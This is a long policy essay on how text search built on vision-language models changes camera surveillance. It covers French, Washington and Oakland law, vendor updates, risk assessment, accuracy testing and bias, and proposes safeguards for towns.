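Suppliers had trained the Olympic software to detect particular events, so the limits in the decree largely matched those of the software's design. The Comité d'évaluation expected this to change. In a footnote, it predicted that the next generation of tools would combine language models with vision-language models and perform very well but be complex to regulate.

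If a supplier replaced the Olympic software with a generative VLM and gave it eight questions, one per event, operators would see the same kinds of alert as before, but the list of events would have become a permission limit. An administrator could change "has someone fallen to the ground?" to "is someone lying on the ground?" and the system would start reporting people who sleep in stations. This would be illegal under the French law, which says the software may signal only the listed events and produce no other result. But an inspector could no longer check for this using the supplier's list of categories, and would have to read the eight questions, check who can edit them, and make sure the system isn't storing embeddings for some other use.

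The law also requires training data to be relevant, adequate and representative. A supplier can try to show that a fall detector trained on videos of falls meets this requirement. Showing the same for a model trained on billions of internet pictures is much harder, so a strict reading might keep VLMs out of the French system.

La Quadrature du Net opposed authorisation by function from the start, and its *Dossier VSA* (2023) has a section on the "impasse" of legalising the technology use by use. The extensions support part of that concern, because a law for one summer's Olympics could now run for years. But the list of eight events has changed less than the dates and places. Publishing the list makes it easy to see when someone adds a ninth event, which is an advantage over stating a purpose such as "public safety".

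### American approval laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR or the AI Act, but about two dozen cities and counties have ordinances that require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before an agency uses it. Oakland, California, has one of the best known. Its city council must approve new technology, as well as any use of existing technology for a purpose, in a manner or in a location that it hasn't already approved.

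Suppose a police department has approval for plate readers and the vendor adds text search. Oakland's wording makes "manner" a separate condition, and finding cars by a political bumper sticker is a different manner of searching from typing a plate, even if both are for solving crimes. The department could argue that nothing is new because the cameras, the contract and the purpose are the same. That argument would be much stronger under an ordinance that covers only the purchase of new equipment and has no condition on manner.

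State plate-reader laws are more specific. In March 2026, HeraldNet's *Automated license plate reader regulations close to becoming WA law* (2026) counted at least 16 states with such laws besides Washington, while Government Technology's *Washington State Is Poised to Rein in License Plate Readers* counted at least 23. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) took effect on 30 March, and Flock itself calls it one of the strictest.

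Under SB 6002, police may search plate-reader data by plate number or "vehicle characteristics" if an officer decides that these are relevant to investigating a vehicle linked to something the law specifies, such as a theft, a missing person or a serious enough crime. A text search for a blue van with a roof rack can meet that test, but a search of the same pictures for a pedestrian in a headscarf can't, because a headscarf is neither a plate number nor a vehicle characteristic. Agencies also may not use the system to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, so searching for bumper stickers to find out who supports a cause would be illegal.

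SB 6002's definition of plate-reader data excludes recordings from dashboard and body-worn cameras, unless someone indexes them or makes them searchable by person or vehicle to identify or track somebody. Creating such an index therefore brings old footage under the law, whether or not the camera counts as new technology. But the law doesn't cover a police department's fixed video cameras if they aren't connected to plate-reading software, so it doesn't regulate text search on them.

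SB 6002 also bars vendors from changing a system "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. The word "or" weakens this rule considerably, because a vendor could argue that emailing the agency the day before is enough. When an agency registers a system with the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the head of the agency must certify that the system meets the law's requirements. SB 6002 does not expressly require a new certification when a feature is added later.

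Vendors can change a system for a whole state at once. In an email to Californian agencies, Flock Safety (2026) listed changes it had made during 2025 to help them follow state law. It had switched off National Lookup, blocked sharing with agencies in other states, added keyword filters and required officers to choose an offence type before searching. These changes limited what officers could do, but an update could also let them do more.

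### A doorbell that gained text search

No public body has to approve an update to a home camera. In late 2024, Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbells that record visitors, introduced Smart Video Search. It let subscribers to Ring's most expensive plan search clips from cameras they already owned by typing a description. Someone who had bought a doorbell to see who was at the door could now look for every clip of a person with a red bicycle. The owner may have agreed to the new feature, but the neighbours and delivery workers in the recordings had no say.

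When Ring later added facial recognition, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, which have laws on biometric data or facial recognition. Those laws affected the launch because they apply to face data. They are much less help against text search, which can find a person by their bicycle without recognizing a face.

The situation would be only slightly different in Europe. The AI Act places no deployer duties on people who use a system privately. The GDPR also exempts purely household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Ryneš (2014) that a home camera covering the public street isn't exempt. An owner whose doorbell films the pavement would therefore need to consider whether text search fits the original purpose of the recording. Few owners will know this, and no authority could check them all.

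### Whether existing laws are enough

There is a good case that technology-neutral laws already cover all this. Purpose limitation applies to a search whether a person or a model carries it out, and Oakland's "manner" condition applies even to software that was unknown when the council passed it. A law that names VLMs could be out of date within two years. CNIL's finding against Veesion also relied on general data-protection rules.

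In 2022, however, CNIL concluded that general rules couldn't provide a legal basis for police use of these cameras in public spaces. It argued that automated analysis changes the degree and nature of surveillance, so only a specific law could authorise it. On that view, a neutral law can forbid a new use but isn't a sufficient legal basis for allowing one.

The bigger weakness is practical. Purpose limitation applies as soon as a text search box is added, but no one has to tell the council, the data-protection authority or the people on the recordings about the change. Neutral laws are broad enough to cover most of these searches, with the AI Act's biometric rules as the main exception, but they need something that makes an organisation reconsider how it uses the system when the software changes.

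### When an update needs fresh approval

A town can write its own rule for this. It should install security fixes immediately and put every other update through these steps:

1. Compare the inventory before and after the update, and record every change.
2. If the vendor has replaced a model, repeat the trial searches even if the menus look the same. A phrase that used to fail and now works is a new capability.
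3. Check whether the original approval describes the new use. A general phrase such as "public safety" isn't enough.
4. Send the update back to whoever gave the original approval if it adds searches for people, sensitive characteristics, standing alerts, older footage or access for outsiders. The feature stays off until they decide, with a new impact assessment where the law requires one.
5. Let a named official approve smaller changes and publish a short note about each.

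| Update | Decision |
|---|---|
| Better plate reading at night | Official approves after a repeat trial |
| Sharing with other states switched off | Official approves |
| Text search for vehicles, where the approval covers only plate numbers | Official checks whether the phrases can reveal beliefs; if so, fresh approval |
| Text search for people | Fresh approval |
| New model, same menus | Repeat the trial, then decide |

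The third row shows that the rule leaves room for judgement. Some towns will prefer to send every text search back to the council, which is simpler but takes up meeting time.

None of this works if the vendor can switch features on remotely, so the town needs matching terms in its contract:

- The vendor gives 60 days' written notice of any change to recognition, permitted queries or data reach, and waits for written consent. This replaces Washington's "or" with "and".
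- New features arrive switched off for every account, including those of the vendor's staff.
- Security fixes come separately, so that the town can refuse a feature without running unsafe software.
- The vendor names every model and version in use and gives the town a test account before replacing one.
- The vendor doesn't index footage recorded before the town approved the search.
- If the town refuses or withdraws a feature, the vendor deletes the embeddings and labels made for it.
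- Any statement that the product "cannot" do something is a warranty, and the town may leave without penalty if it turns out to be false.

A small town may not have the bargaining power to get all of these clauses. The one most worth insisting on keeps new features off by default, because it gives the town time to use the rest of the procedure.

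## Assessing risk when the uses cannot be listed

Many impact assessments start with a list of what the system does. The assessor scores each function for how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and multiplies the two scores. This works for a camera that counts cars because the list has one entry. With text search, users supply the functions and keep adding new ones after the assessment is finished.

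### Why scoring each function fails

A full list of uses would be far too long to assess. SAM 3's main training set contains 4 million phrases, and an assessor who spent one minute on each, working day and night, would need more than seven years.

A search phrase also has no fixed risk. Searching for "woman with a blue pushchair" might help police find a missing mother, or help a violent man find his former wife. The words, the model and the camera are the same in both cases, so no single risk score fits both. Averaging scores across a system's functions can also hide the worst case. If nine functions score 1 out of 25 and a tenth scores 20, the average is 2.9, which makes the system look low-risk.

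Even a complete list of what the developers intended would miss some abilities. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, studied models that find more pictures of a particular object, such as one car. They removed every person from the training videos, then tested whether the models could match pictures of the same person. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 and were higher when the right pictures came nearer the top of the search results. A version of CLIP scored 86.8 after training without people in the videos and 88.7 after training with them.

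CLIP's original training included images of people, so a better test is the version that Nguyen and colleagues trained from scratch without them, which still scored 78.4. On low-resolution images like those from surveillance cameras, the two versions trained without people scored only 33.8 and 19.6, far too low for reliable identification. But the function of such a product would be listed only as "finds objects", so nobody would have scored the risk to people.

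Developers can make the same mistake. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) argues in its ethics statement that a model evaluated on its dataset, which contains no human identifiers, "cannot perform surveillance tasks" without further training on sensitive data. The results from Nguyen and colleagues give good reason to doubt this, because leaving people out of a test doesn't remove a model's ability to match them.

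### Five questions to ask instead

The replacement procedure starts with counts of the people in view, the user accounts, the cameras and the days of footage, because an assessor can count these but not the possible queries.

1. **Who could be harmed?** List the groups of people the camera records, including those who never use the service. Ask someone from each group what they wouldn't want a stranger to find out.
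2. **Who can search, and what might they want?** Go through the accounts, including the vendor's, and consider careless and malicious motives as well as official ones. Police have given "sexy" and "weird kid" as reasons for Flock searches, as Tsui (2026), in *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock*, reports.
3. **What can one query draw on?** Take the cameras, storage periods and linked records from the inventory, then add what the user already knows. A former husband knows his wife's coat, car and working hours.
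4. **What does a match lead to?** Follow the result to the next decision, such as a phone call, a disciplinary meeting or an arrest, and note who checks it first.
5. **Can the harm be undone?** A wrong vehicle count can be corrected, but nobody can make a stalker forget an address.

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to judge the risk from a picture. It describes an adversary by what other information they have, their technical abilities and their goal. A risk is severe when the adversary needs little or no other information to reach the goal. The framework covers single images, so for video the assessor also has to consider repeated sightings of the same person.

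The assessor should turn the answers into short scenarios, each specifying the person affected, the user, the search and the consequence, and shouldn't average them. Any scenario that ends in serious, irreversible harm needs a control that works before the search runs, because a query log only helps afterwards.

This procedure will miss some scenarios too, but the measures it leads to also reduce the harm from searches that nobody predicted. For example, cutting storage from 30 days to three removes nine tenths of the footage that any query can search.

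### A car park before and after text search

Suppose a town has a camera at the entrance to a car park, next to a mosque and a square where marches often start. The software counts vehicles, and the town keeps 30 days of video in case a driver reports damage. The vendor then offers text search.

| Question | Counting vehicles | With text search |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be harmed? | Mainly drivers, if someone misuses the video | Drivers, attendants, worshippers, marchers and passers-by |
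| Who can search, and why? | Two employees who look up damage claims | Twelve employees, the vendor's support staff and the police, for work, out of curiosity or for personal reasons |
| What can one query draw on? | Hourly totals, or video that someone has to watch | All 720 hours of video, plus payment records that link cars to names |
| What does a match lead to? | A "full" sign or an insurance claim | A home address, a disciplinary meeting or a police stop |
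| Can the harm be undone? | Usually | Often not |
| Decision | Approve | Reject as proposed; consider vehicle searches for damage claims, with fewer users and shorter storage |

Both columns describe the same camera and recordings. The first assessment wasn't necessarily careless, but it relied on few people watching 720 hours of video.

A single user with a login could use the system to stalk someone. An employee could search for a former partner's coat, learn where she parks every Tuesday, and wait for her. The clips may also reveal who she is with. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) treats relationships as a separate privacy risk because a VLM can use posture, closeness and shared activity to guess whether two people are friends, relatives or a couple. Such stalking can cause irreversible harm even if the search works as advertised.

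The attendants are in view for their whole shift and can't easily avoid the camera. A manager could search for "attendant sitting down" and collect a month of clips that leave out the hours spent standing. The assessor should ask whether the town would use such clips in disciplinary cases, and whether the attendant would see the full recording.

At the mosque and the square, a search could produce a list of people who attended a service or carried a particular sign. The town can't recall that list once someone has passed it on. Knowing that such a search is possible may also keep people away. People who film a march could be identified through their own footage. *Who Is Ego?* (2026), which studies how to match footage from a body-worn camera to its wearer in another camera's view, warns that the technique could single out journalists, protesters or witnesses.

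Searches by apparent race can harm people even if the model makes no mistakes. If a witness says that a Black man broke into a car, and 40 Black men used the car park that day, a perfect search returns all 40, at least 39 of whom had nothing to do with the break-in. The labels are also unreliable. People who labelled images for Tsaprazlis and colleagues agreed on only 55 to 68 per cent of the more subjective attributes, which included race, emotional state and lifestyle.

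False accusations become more likely when a model describes events instead of just finding clothes or objects. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems on 27 British police body-camera recordings. Their own system did best on most measures, but 13.6 per cent of the events it reported had no support in the recording. If that rate applied to the car park, about 14 of every 100 reports such as "man tries car door" would describe something the video doesn't show. Most of the recordings were of serious incidents, so the rate in the car park could be quite different.

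### What models infer about people

Besides finding visible things such as a red coat, a VLM can guess at things nobody can see directly, such as a person's income or whether they are married. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), using 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published online. They asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba to infer seven facts about the person who made each video. Sixty human raters did the same for ten videos each.

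The models could answer "unknown", and the accuracy figures leave those answers out. In the best results, one model was right in 92 per cent of its answers about gender, and another in 94 per cent of its answers about marital status, compared with 67 and 48 per cent for the human raters. Zhang and colleagues call the models' abilities "superhuman". But the best model for occupation, which was right in 77 per cent of its answers, answered only 3.5 per cent of the time, so it gave the right occupation in fewer than 3 per cent of all cases.

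The table shows results for Alibaba's qwen-vl-max, which was given the full videos and answered more often than most models. The last two columns count "unknown" as a miss.

| Attribute | Model right when it answered | Model answered "unknown" | Model right overall | Human raters right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 26% | 59% | 67% |
| Age group | 50% | 19% | 40% | 56% |
| Education | 36% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
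| Marital status | 67% | 63% | 24% | 48% |
| Income | 18% | 26% | 14% | 23% |
| Home location | 37% | 26% | 28% | 21% |
| Occupation | 35% | 24% | 27% | 30% |

By this count, the model beat people only on location. The comparison favours the human raters because they always answered, except on location, and so got some right by luck. Still, "superhuman" is too strong a word for these results.

Frequent "unknown" answers may protect someone who appears in one clip, but they give less protection to someone who passes the same camera every day, because one revealing clip may be enough. However, the user can't rely on the model's confidence to find that clip, because in some tests models were more confident when they were wrong.

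Zhang and colleagues also hid one type of object at a time to see which clues mattered. Hiding the people reduced accuracy on occupation by 7 percentage points and on age by 6. It did not significantly change accuracy on education, marital status, income or location, which suggests that the models relied on the surroundings for those. An operator who blurs every person may therefore leave many useful clues in the picture. The models' own explanations did not reliably identify these clues. They gave mobile phones a weight of 93 per cent in judging location, but hiding the phones improved accuracy by almost 9 points.

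These results probably overstate what a car-park camera reveals. People had chosen to publish the videos, many of which showed their homes and hobbies. Accuracy also fell in long shots and when people were hardly visible. But the models are now old. Jin and colleagues asked newer ones to locate 500 street photographs from 18 European cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 15.8 per cent of them within half a kilometre, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, placed 41.6 per cent. A town already knows where its own camera is, but the result shows how much more information a model update can extract from the same picture.

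### "The system holds no sensitive data"

A vendor may truthfully say that its database has no field for religion, health or sexuality, even if a user can work out all three from the footage. In the car-park example, nobody has recorded that a driver is Muslim, but a search may show his car there at prayer time on four Fridays in a row. He may just work nearby. Someone who treats the guess that he is Muslim as fact can harm him whether or not it is right.

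Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, offer a better starting point than a list of database fields. Their taxonomy, based on European and Californian privacy law and on public attitudes, sorts what an image can reveal into six groups:

- biometric data, such as faces and gait
- images of children
- identifying information, which includes health, finances, vehicles, race, religion and political beliefs
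- legally sensitive content, such as nudity and violence
- personal life, including belongings and recognisable places
- people in the background

The car-park camera records something from most of these groups. But the 2025 taxonomy covers each item separately, and the driver's Fridays are revealing only in combination. The team's 2026 framework therefore adds combinations. In its example, a patient's wristband, a clinic's room number and a distinctive treatment device might not identify anyone on their own, but together could narrow the possibilities to a few people.

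A vendor might offer to have a VLM check the footage for sensitive content. In the 2025 study, five small models did this badly. The best scored 27 out of 100 at naming the kinds of private information in one large image collection, and it missed 98 per cent of the images with biometric data. Another model labelled nearly every image safe until the researchers gave it the taxonomy, and then labelled nearly every image private. The 2026 study found that leading models judge severity much better with clear guidance, but still underestimate the risk from combinations.

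People who expect such inferences also worry about inaccurate ones. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about the videos they post and about VLMs. Eight feared that someone could identify or harass them, and six feared constant surveillance and profiling. One worried that a video filmed near a temple could lead a model to record the wrong religion and ethnic background. Eleven of the 17 were students, so the counts are weak evidence about the wider public, but the answers are useful for question one.

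The participants protected themselves by blurring parts of a video, limiting who could watch it or not filming at all. Someone who walks past a car park can do none of this, so the operator has to protect them. The assessment should therefore cover what users could infer from the footage as well as what the system stores, and the town should repeat the assessment when the model changes.

### How good the evidence for benefits is

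Text search can do a lot of good, so an assessment that lists only harms would be one-sided. The main benefits claimed for it are that it saves time, finds missing people and helps solve crimes.

Saving time is the most plausible of these. An operator who checks three pictures instead of 6,000, as in the Elk Grove example, has saved effort on that search, although the example comes from Flock's own page. Mustafa and Husain found that each of their four systems processed a minute of video in under 39 seconds, but this is computer time, and someone still has to check the output. They also cite a randomised trial of software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, which found no change in how long reports took. To their knowledge, no earlier published work had evaluated AI that analyses the video from these cameras. There is good evidence that the software is fast, but much less that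 it saves staff time overall.

Finding missing people may be the best argument for searching by description. Plate readers can't identify someone with dementia who has walked away from home, but a relative can describe their coat, and finding them an hour sooner can matter a great deal. The evaluations of plate readers discussed below concern crime, so they can't show how many missing people text search finds or how much sooner it finds them. A town could collect this evidence by recording, for each such search, whether the person was found, how, and how long it took. The benefit depends mostly on the last few hours of video, so a town could preserve much of it even with a very short storage period.

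Crime is the most researched area, and almost all of that research is on plate readers. Flock Safety claims in *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* that police use its products to solve 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. It combined a 2023 survey of its own customers with FBI data. Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety’s LPR technology on crime clearance rates* reports that one extra camera per officer is associated with a 9.1 per cent increase in the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. Flock conducted that study with criminologists from two universities. One extra camera per officer would mean 50 more cameras for a force of 50, and the association doesn't prove that the cameras caused the increase.

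Independent studies draw more cautious conclusions. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* says that plate readers may improve clearance rates for car theft and robbery under certain conditions. It cites *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019), a study of a large network in one city. Results on preventing crime vary with where the cameras are and how officers use them. Flock Safety also promotes a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which it describes as an independent study showing that vehicle thefts fell 11 per cent after its cameras went live. The company says it supplied data for the paper but did not fund it or influence the findings.

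Local experience can be hard to interpret. Police in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, credit their 25 Flock cameras with helping to solve thefts, but a spokesman said they hadn't done the statistical work to link the technology definitively to the state's property-crime figures, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*.

None of this proves that police solve more crimes when they can search for people by description. A town that already has plate readers should count only the additional benefit of text search, and ask whether a narrower tool could provide it. Mustafa and Husain describe one such tool, KnifeHunter, which takes an officer's photo of a seized knife and finds the closest matches in a catalogue of 543 types. It gives investigators visual search but doesn't let them search for people on the street. Police forces across the UK have used it, although nobody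 has measured its accuracy in the field.

### A person could always have watched the recording

The strongest objection to this approach is that text search adds nothing to the footage. Anyone with access could already look for a headscarf, a protest sign or a former partner. If that risk was acceptable when the town started recording, it is hard to see why faster searching should make it unacceptable.

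Text search can be better for privacy than watching video. An officer who opens three clips sees fewer strangers than one who watches a whole evening of footage. Software can also log each query, whereas nobody knows what a guard watching a screen was looking for. The reply to this point cannot depend on VLMs being better than people at guessing private facts, because the benchmark gives only mixed support for that.

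A much stronger reply is that an index removes most of the time and expense of searching. A month of video from one camera lasts 720 hours. Watching it at eight times normal speed takes 90 hours, or more than two working weeks, and costs £1,350 if the viewer earns £15 an hour. A second question may mean watching it all again. Once the video is indexed, another query costs almost nothing. A jealous employee is unlikely to spend 90 hours watching footage of a car park, and a manager would probably notice, but the same employee could type a query in a few seconds.

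Human viewing also doesn't scale. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera video. One person working 1,840 hours a year would need more than six and a half years to watch it at normal speed. Officers said that prosecutors and other investigators were often unable to view the footage. If people with a professional reason to watch a recording often can't, someone is very unlikely to search all of it out of curiosity. A large manual search also needs many viewers, any of whom could refuse or report it.

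The difference is larger for old footage, because an index also covers people nobody noticed when the camera recorded them. A guard watching live won't remember every car from four weeks ago, and finding one driver's earlier visits by hand means reviewing the whole month's footage.

The objection holds for some searches. If the employee knows that his former partner parked at five o'clock on Tuesday, he can find her in a few minutes without AI. Text search adds little in that case, and the town should have controlled access to the video from the start. Short storage also narrows the gap between manual search and text search, since a person can watch one day of video from one camera in three hours at eight times normal speed. The same day from 100 cameras takes 300 hours, so short storage narrows the gap less as the network grows.

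An assessor can therefore ask how long each scenario would take without the software. If it would take five minutes, the risk already exists, and the town should fix it whether or not it buys text search. If it would take 90 hours, the effort required has been protecting people, and the town needs another safeguard before it starts using the software.

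## Testing accuracy when the queries are unlimited

Before the town's junction camera gained text search, testing it took an afternoon. Someone counted the cars in an hour of video and compared the total with the software's count. A closed-vocabulary detector with twenty categories takes more work to test, but the results still fit in a table with twenty rows.

Each row usually has three numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of wheelchairs that the software finds. *Precision* is the share of its results that show a wheelchair. The *false-match rate* is the share of pictures without a wheelchair that it returns. A tester can also work out each number separately for different groups of people. This is easiest in face recognition, where the software's only task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition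 algorithms on about 18 million pictures. It found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a text box.

### Why no test covers every phrase

As in the risk assessment, there are far too many possible queries to check one by one. Success with one phrase is also weak evidence that similar phrases will work, as the rifle searches by Faber and colleagues showed.

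Many phrases also have no single correct interpretation. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which can be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. People searching street camera footage could disagree about whether "person with a bag" includes someone with a rucksack.

A tester can estimate from a sample how often the software fails on a particular kind of query, but can't certify the search box as a whole because the possible queries are unlimited.

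### SA-Co, a benchmark with 207,000 phrases

Meta built the largest test of this kind, Segment Anything with Concepts (SA-Co), to evaluate SAM 3. It has 207,000 phrases, 121,000 images and videos, and more than 3 million pairs of a phrase with an image or video. In most pairs, the phrase describes something that isn't in the image or video. Many of these are hard negatives, phrases that are easily confused with a correct one. For a picture of a pink rose, the software may have to reject "red rose" and "pink flamingo".

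To handle ambiguity, Meta had three people independently mark the objects in its Gold subset, and SAM 3 gets credit for agreeing with any of them. The hard negatives have only one label each, because three would have cost too much. The benchmark ignores every detection with a confidence below 0.5. A real product also needs a fixed threshold, and a model that works only when someone adjusts the threshold for each phrase is hard to use. The main score is a product:

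score = 100 × quality of the masks × accuracy about presence

The first factor runs from 0 to 1 and is measured only on pictures that contain the object. The second is a correlation that equals 1 if the software is always right about whether the object is there, and 0 if it does no better than guessing. SAM 3 scored about 0.66 and 0.82, which multiplied together give 54 out of 100. People scored 72.8, so SAM 3 reached 74 per cent of the human score.

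The human score depends heavily on which annotators are compared. For each phrase, Carion and colleagues used the two annotators who agreed best, which gave a score of 76.2 on one part of the benchmark. Choosing the pairs at random gave 55.5. A tester who relies on one annotator will therefore count many reasonable answers as errors.

Even this benchmark has very little data on any single phrase. The Gold subset has 51,800 phrases but only about 26,000 pairs in which the object is present, or about one for every two phrases. It can measure SAM 3's average accuracy, but a town that cares about wheelchairs has to test how well the model finds them.

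Scores also vary widely across the categories that make up the average. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), SAM 3 scored 65.5 on sports equipment, 61.1 on crowded scenes and 42.5 on a set of common concepts such as "Jeep" and "ballot box". Adding an AI verifier raised the score for attributes from 54.9 to 71.1 but barely changed the score for crowded scenes.

SAM 3 did worse on video, reaching 57 to 71 per cent of the human score on three collections. These included YouTube videos and recordings from smart glasses, but no footage from fixed security cameras. A town can copy the design of SA-Co, but it shouldn't expect the same scores.

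### A smaller test for one town

An accuracy test can reuse the inventory's trial with volunteers at the junction camera, but it needs more people and more passes to measure how often the system is right.

Some of the test queries should be a random sample of real searches, taken from a pilot or from the log of a neighbouring police force. The others should come from the scenarios in the risk assessment, because the most harmful searches may be rare in the log or absent from it. Someone other than the vendor should write the full list before running any of the searches.

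Each query should test one skill. If a search for "the red van on the left marked Florist" fails, the tester can't tell whether the problem was the colour, the position or the writing. *Falcon Perception* describes a benchmark of about 5,000 samples that separates five types of query: objects, attributes, written text, positions and relations. The table adds numbers, exclusions and events, and gives a near miss for each type.

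| Type of query | Example | Near miss to film |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "wheelchair" | A pram |
| Attribute | "person in a green coat" | A person in a grey coat with a green bag |
| Written text | "van marked Florist" | A van marked Flooring |
| Position | "person behind the barrier" | A person in front of it |
| Relation | "woman carrying a child" | A woman walking beside a child |
| Number | "three people on a bench" | Four people on a bench |
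| Exclusion | "cyclist without a helmet" | A cyclist with a helmet |
| Event | "person falling over" | A person kneeling to tie a shoelace |

The volunteers should repeat the scenes by day and at night, in rain, close to the camera and far away, and on more than one camera. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) shows how accuracy can fall on unfamiliar cameras. Rashidi built simple detectors that learn what is normal in one collection of surveillance video and flag whatever looks different. Each detector's score was the chance that it rated an unusual frame as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.704 on video from the same collection and 0.499 on the other collections. DINOv2, the image model that did best on familiar scenes, did worst on new ones. These detectors don't accept text queries, and they depend on the background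 more than a search for a green coat would. Text search may therefore carry over better, but a vendor's result from another city's cameras still isn't enough.

The tester also has to set the threshold before the test, using separate footage. Otherwise it's easy to pick the value that gives the best result. If the product only ranks clips and has no threshold, the tester can count how many of the first ten are right, including in searches where nothing in the footage matches.

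The final report should have a row for each type of query and show day and night results separately. A single figure such as "92 per cent accurate" would depend mostly on how many easy queries the tester included.

### Where near misses cause trouble

A model can outline an object perfectly even when the object doesn't match the phrase it was given. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,146 edited pictures, each paired with one correct phrase and one misleading one. In one picture, a teddy bear sits in the snow and the misleading phrase is "polar bear". SAM 3 accepted 21.2 per cent of the misleading phrases, while Grounded SAM 2, which combines an open-vocabulary detector with an older version of SAM, accepted 94.5 per cent.

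Strange backgrounds and surface patterns rarely fooled SAM 3, with rates of 7.9 and 10.3 per cent respectively. The rate rose to 66.3 per cent when an edited image kept an object's shape but changed its material. For example, SAM 3 might accept "living dove" for a crystal sculpture of a dove. On a street, the equivalent would be mistaking a shop-window mannequin for a person, or perhaps a toy gun for a real one. An agent that used GPT-5.5 to check SAM 3's results cut the overall rate to 13.5 per cent, although it did slightly worse than SAM 3 alone on strange backgrounds.

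Queries that exclude something are harder still. CLIP-type models often treat a description as a collection of words, so "no" has little effect. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) gives the example of "a kitchen with no toaster". Looking for a kitchen helps, but it can't separate kitchens with toasters from those without. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) therefore sorts pictures into three sets: those that fit the whole query, those that contain both the wanted thing and the excluded one, and those that lack the wanted thing. The second set is the hardest, so a test of "cyclist without a helmet" needs plenty of cyclists with helmets. If it contains only bare-headed cyclists and parked cars, a system that ignores "without" can get a perfect score.

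Many models perform close to chance on NegBench, a benchmark for queries that contain negation, according to *HANCLIP* (2026). Training for negation doesn't reliably solve the problem. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one model trained this way failed completely on negated queries. SAM 3 has the same weakness. In *CASE* (2026), its masks for text prompts of the form "[category] except [item]" overlapped the correct ones by only 5.8 per cent on average. The overlap was 28.8 per cent with one example marked in a picture and 39.1 per cent with five.

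Counting works much better. On two counting benchmarks, SAM 3 gave the exact number in 93.8 and 86.2 per cent of pictures. A town could reasonably allow the query "how many people are waiting?" while blocking searches for people who lack a particular item.

### Ten matches in a million pictures

A search with good error rates can still return mostly wrong results when its target is rare. If ten pictures in an index of 1,000,000 show a person the police want, a search with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent would return about nine correct matches and 1,000 false ones.

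- Correct results: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Wrong results: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

So about 9 of the 1,009 results are right. A vendor could still say the software is "99.9 per cent accurate", because it classifies that share of the pictures correctly. One camera recording one picture a second produces a million pictures in less than 12 days.

If the false-match rate were a hundred times lower, the search would return about 10 wrong results and 9 right ones. Narrowing the search can help even more. If the police know the camera and the hour, and all ten pictures are among the 3,600 from that hour, the original error rates give 9 right results and about 4 wrong ones. Searching less data therefore improves accuracy as well as privacy.

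This calculation counts every picture above the threshold as a search result. If the software ranks them well, the first ten may be much better matches than the other 999. But the user can't assume that, so the test should report the precision of the first ten results separately.

### What 300 queries can prove

Suppose the town runs 300 randomly chosen queries and none fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

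p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

The town can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of such queries fail. If three of the 300 had failed, the upper limit would be about 2.6 per cent.

The result applies only to queries like those in the sample. If 2 per cent of the searches concern wheelchairs, crutches and other mobility aids, the sample will contain about six of them, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent on such searches. A sample of searches from 2026 doesn't cover what officers will type after a new kind of crime, or what a stalker would type. The town would also have to repeat the test after a model update.

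It's usually better to divide the 300 queries equally among five types of search. If the 60 queries for each type produced no failures, the upper bound on that type's failure rate would be just under 5 per cent. This is weaker than a bound of 1 per cent, but more useful to someone deciding which types of search to allow.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A text search can treat groups unequally even if the query doesn't mention them. A search for "person in a green coat" may work less well for people with dark skin at night, or for wheelchair users, whose coats are partly hidden. The easiest way to test this is to have volunteers of different skin tones, ages and builds, with and without mobility aids, take turns wearing the same coats and carrying the same bags, so that clothing can't explain any differences in the results.

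The tester should measure missed people and false matches separately, because they cause different harms. If the software misses older people more often, it is worse at finding a missing person with dementia. If it wrongly matches young Black men more often, more of them will be stopped by police.

In the original CLIP tests, Radford and colleagues had the model sort photographs of faces into categories that included animals and terms such as "thief" and "suspicious person". It put about 14 per cent of the pictures of Black people into a non-human category, against less than 8 per cent for every other racial group. It put 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women into a crime-related category. When the researchers added the category "child", the model put far fewer people under 20 into the non-human and crime-related categories.

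In that last result, adding one phrase changed the errors even though the pictures and model stayed the same. A product that passes a fairness test on a fixed list may therefore fail it when users choose their own wording. A portrait also can't show whether someone is a "thief", so the tester should recommend blocking search terms like this instead of trying to make the errors equal.

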